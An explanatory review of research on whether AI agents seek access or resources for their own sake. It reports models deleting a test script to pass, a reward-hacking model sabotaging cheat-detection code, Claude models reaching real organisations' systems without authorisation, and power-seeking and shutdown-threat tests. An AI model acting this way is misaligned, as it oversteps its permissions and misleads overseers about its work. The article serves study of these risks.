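Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 of 100 attempts. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those took it towards the key, compared with perhaps half expected by chance.

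In another test, the model could take either of two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem important. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the model valued the key itself.

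Language models can also seek information they don't need. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model called Gopher evaluated mathematical expressions and could ask about unknown quantities. Asking had become part of how it did the task, and it still asked a question when it already had every value.

Later training may not remove a goal that a system learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small maze agents to seek an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of the agents to seek a second object. These agents often remained attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked those features. Language models are also trained in stages, but experiments on maze agents can't show how strongly a language model's early goals persist.

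### Do language models take more access than they need?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven language models administer an isolated computer system, doing routine jobs such as setting up user accounts. Another model judged whether they had gathered resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown more than the job required.

The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those flags, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from zero for one model to 5.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's flagged actions were probably misunderstandings. It could see the names of later tasks, and sometimes it guessed what they involved and started on them without being asked. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues told Gemini outright to seek more power, so it could at least detect obvious cases.

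Such behaviour was more common when models struggled. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Models that sought access for its own sake might seek it during easy tasks too. The pattern is consistent with models trying more drastic steps, or becoming confused, when a task is going badly.

In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be shut down if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then often went back to repair earlier failures, and gave the threat as its reason. This doesn't show that it valued staying in operation for its own sake, because it also needed to keep running to finish its work.

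The study's tasks were short, at most 25 turns each, and its seven models are no longer the most capable. The judge also ignored unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. The low rates are therefore reassuring about routine work by these models, but less so about newer models that work on their own for days.

### Can rewarded shortcuts spread?

Some models in the SysAdmin study cheated on the tests that checked their work. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. Passing a test is normally a sign that a program works, but here the model tried to get that sign without doing the work. Unlike collecting useless keys, which lowers an agent's reward, cheating on a test can earn the full reward if the test alone determines it.

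In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns such shortcuts can also behave worse in other situations. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. After it learned to cheat, it tried in 12 per cent of trials to sabotage code meant to help detect cheating.

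When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less. What the model learned apparently depended on whether cheating broke a rule, not just on which actions earned rewards. The study is evidence that a rewarded habit can change a model's behaviour more broadly, but it did not test whether the model had come to value resources or access for their own sake.

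### Reckless pursuit of a task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

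Anthropic identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, which it defined as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task" and no attempts to evade oversight.

These findings suggest that access was a means of completing the exercise. Further tests of Claude Opus 4.7 support this view. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model was much less likely to proceed. Claude Mythos 5, however, stopped only when Anthropic provided unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

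Recklessness can do as much damage as a desire for access, but the two need different remedies. A reckless system needs to give more weight to harm and to the limits of its instructions. A system that values access for its own sake might seek it even after finishing its task, or during a task that doesn't require it. The incidents are weak evidence about whether the models value access in this way, because they had a task for which more access seemed useful. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

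### An experiment that could tell them apart

To test whether a system values access for itself, researchers need a task in which access is useless and costs something to obtain. As with gathering resources in general, the system should weigh the cost, *C*, against Δ*p* × *V*, the expected rise in its chance of success times the value of success. If access also has a value *u* in itself, the system should seek it when:

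Δ*p* × *V* + *u* > *C*

If the system knows that access won't help, Δ*p* is zero, and it should seek access only if *u* is greater than *C*. Researchers could roughly estimate how much the system values access by raising *C* until it stops seeking access.

A mistaken belief could produce the same behaviour. If success is worth 100 and gaining access carries a penalty of 2, a system that wrongly expects access to raise its chance of success by 3 percentage points will seek it, because the expected gain is 0.03 × 100 = 3. Researchers would therefore need to check what the system believes. Arghal and colleagues began to do this by reconstructing GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if that picture had been accurate, so many of its failures probably came from mistakes about the grid rather than from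 a different goal.

The system might also be acting out of habit. Researchers could test this by blocking its usual way of getting access and seeing whether it looks for another.

| Why the system seeks access | If it knows access is useless | If its usual method also stops working |
|---|---|---|
| To complete the task | It stops | It does not look for another |
| Habit | It may continue | It repeats the old method or gives up |
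| For its own sake | It continues if the cost is low enough | It looks for another |

Access must also expire at the end of the task, or the system could have a good reason to save it for later. To test whether training causes a model to seek access for its own sake, researchers could train one copy on tasks where extra access nearly always helps and another on tasks where it is often useless. If only the first copy gave something up to get useless access, its training would be the likely cause.

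*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simpler test, based on language models' stated preferences. The test used 20 invented situations, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one nothing. A starting state with a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome should be worth 7 as a means. If a model valued that state at 9, the extra 2 might be value it placed on the state itself. More capable models' preferences fitted the pattern for means more closely, which is some evidence against the idea that they confuse means with ends. But a model's stated preferences may not match what it does when it has a chance to gain access.
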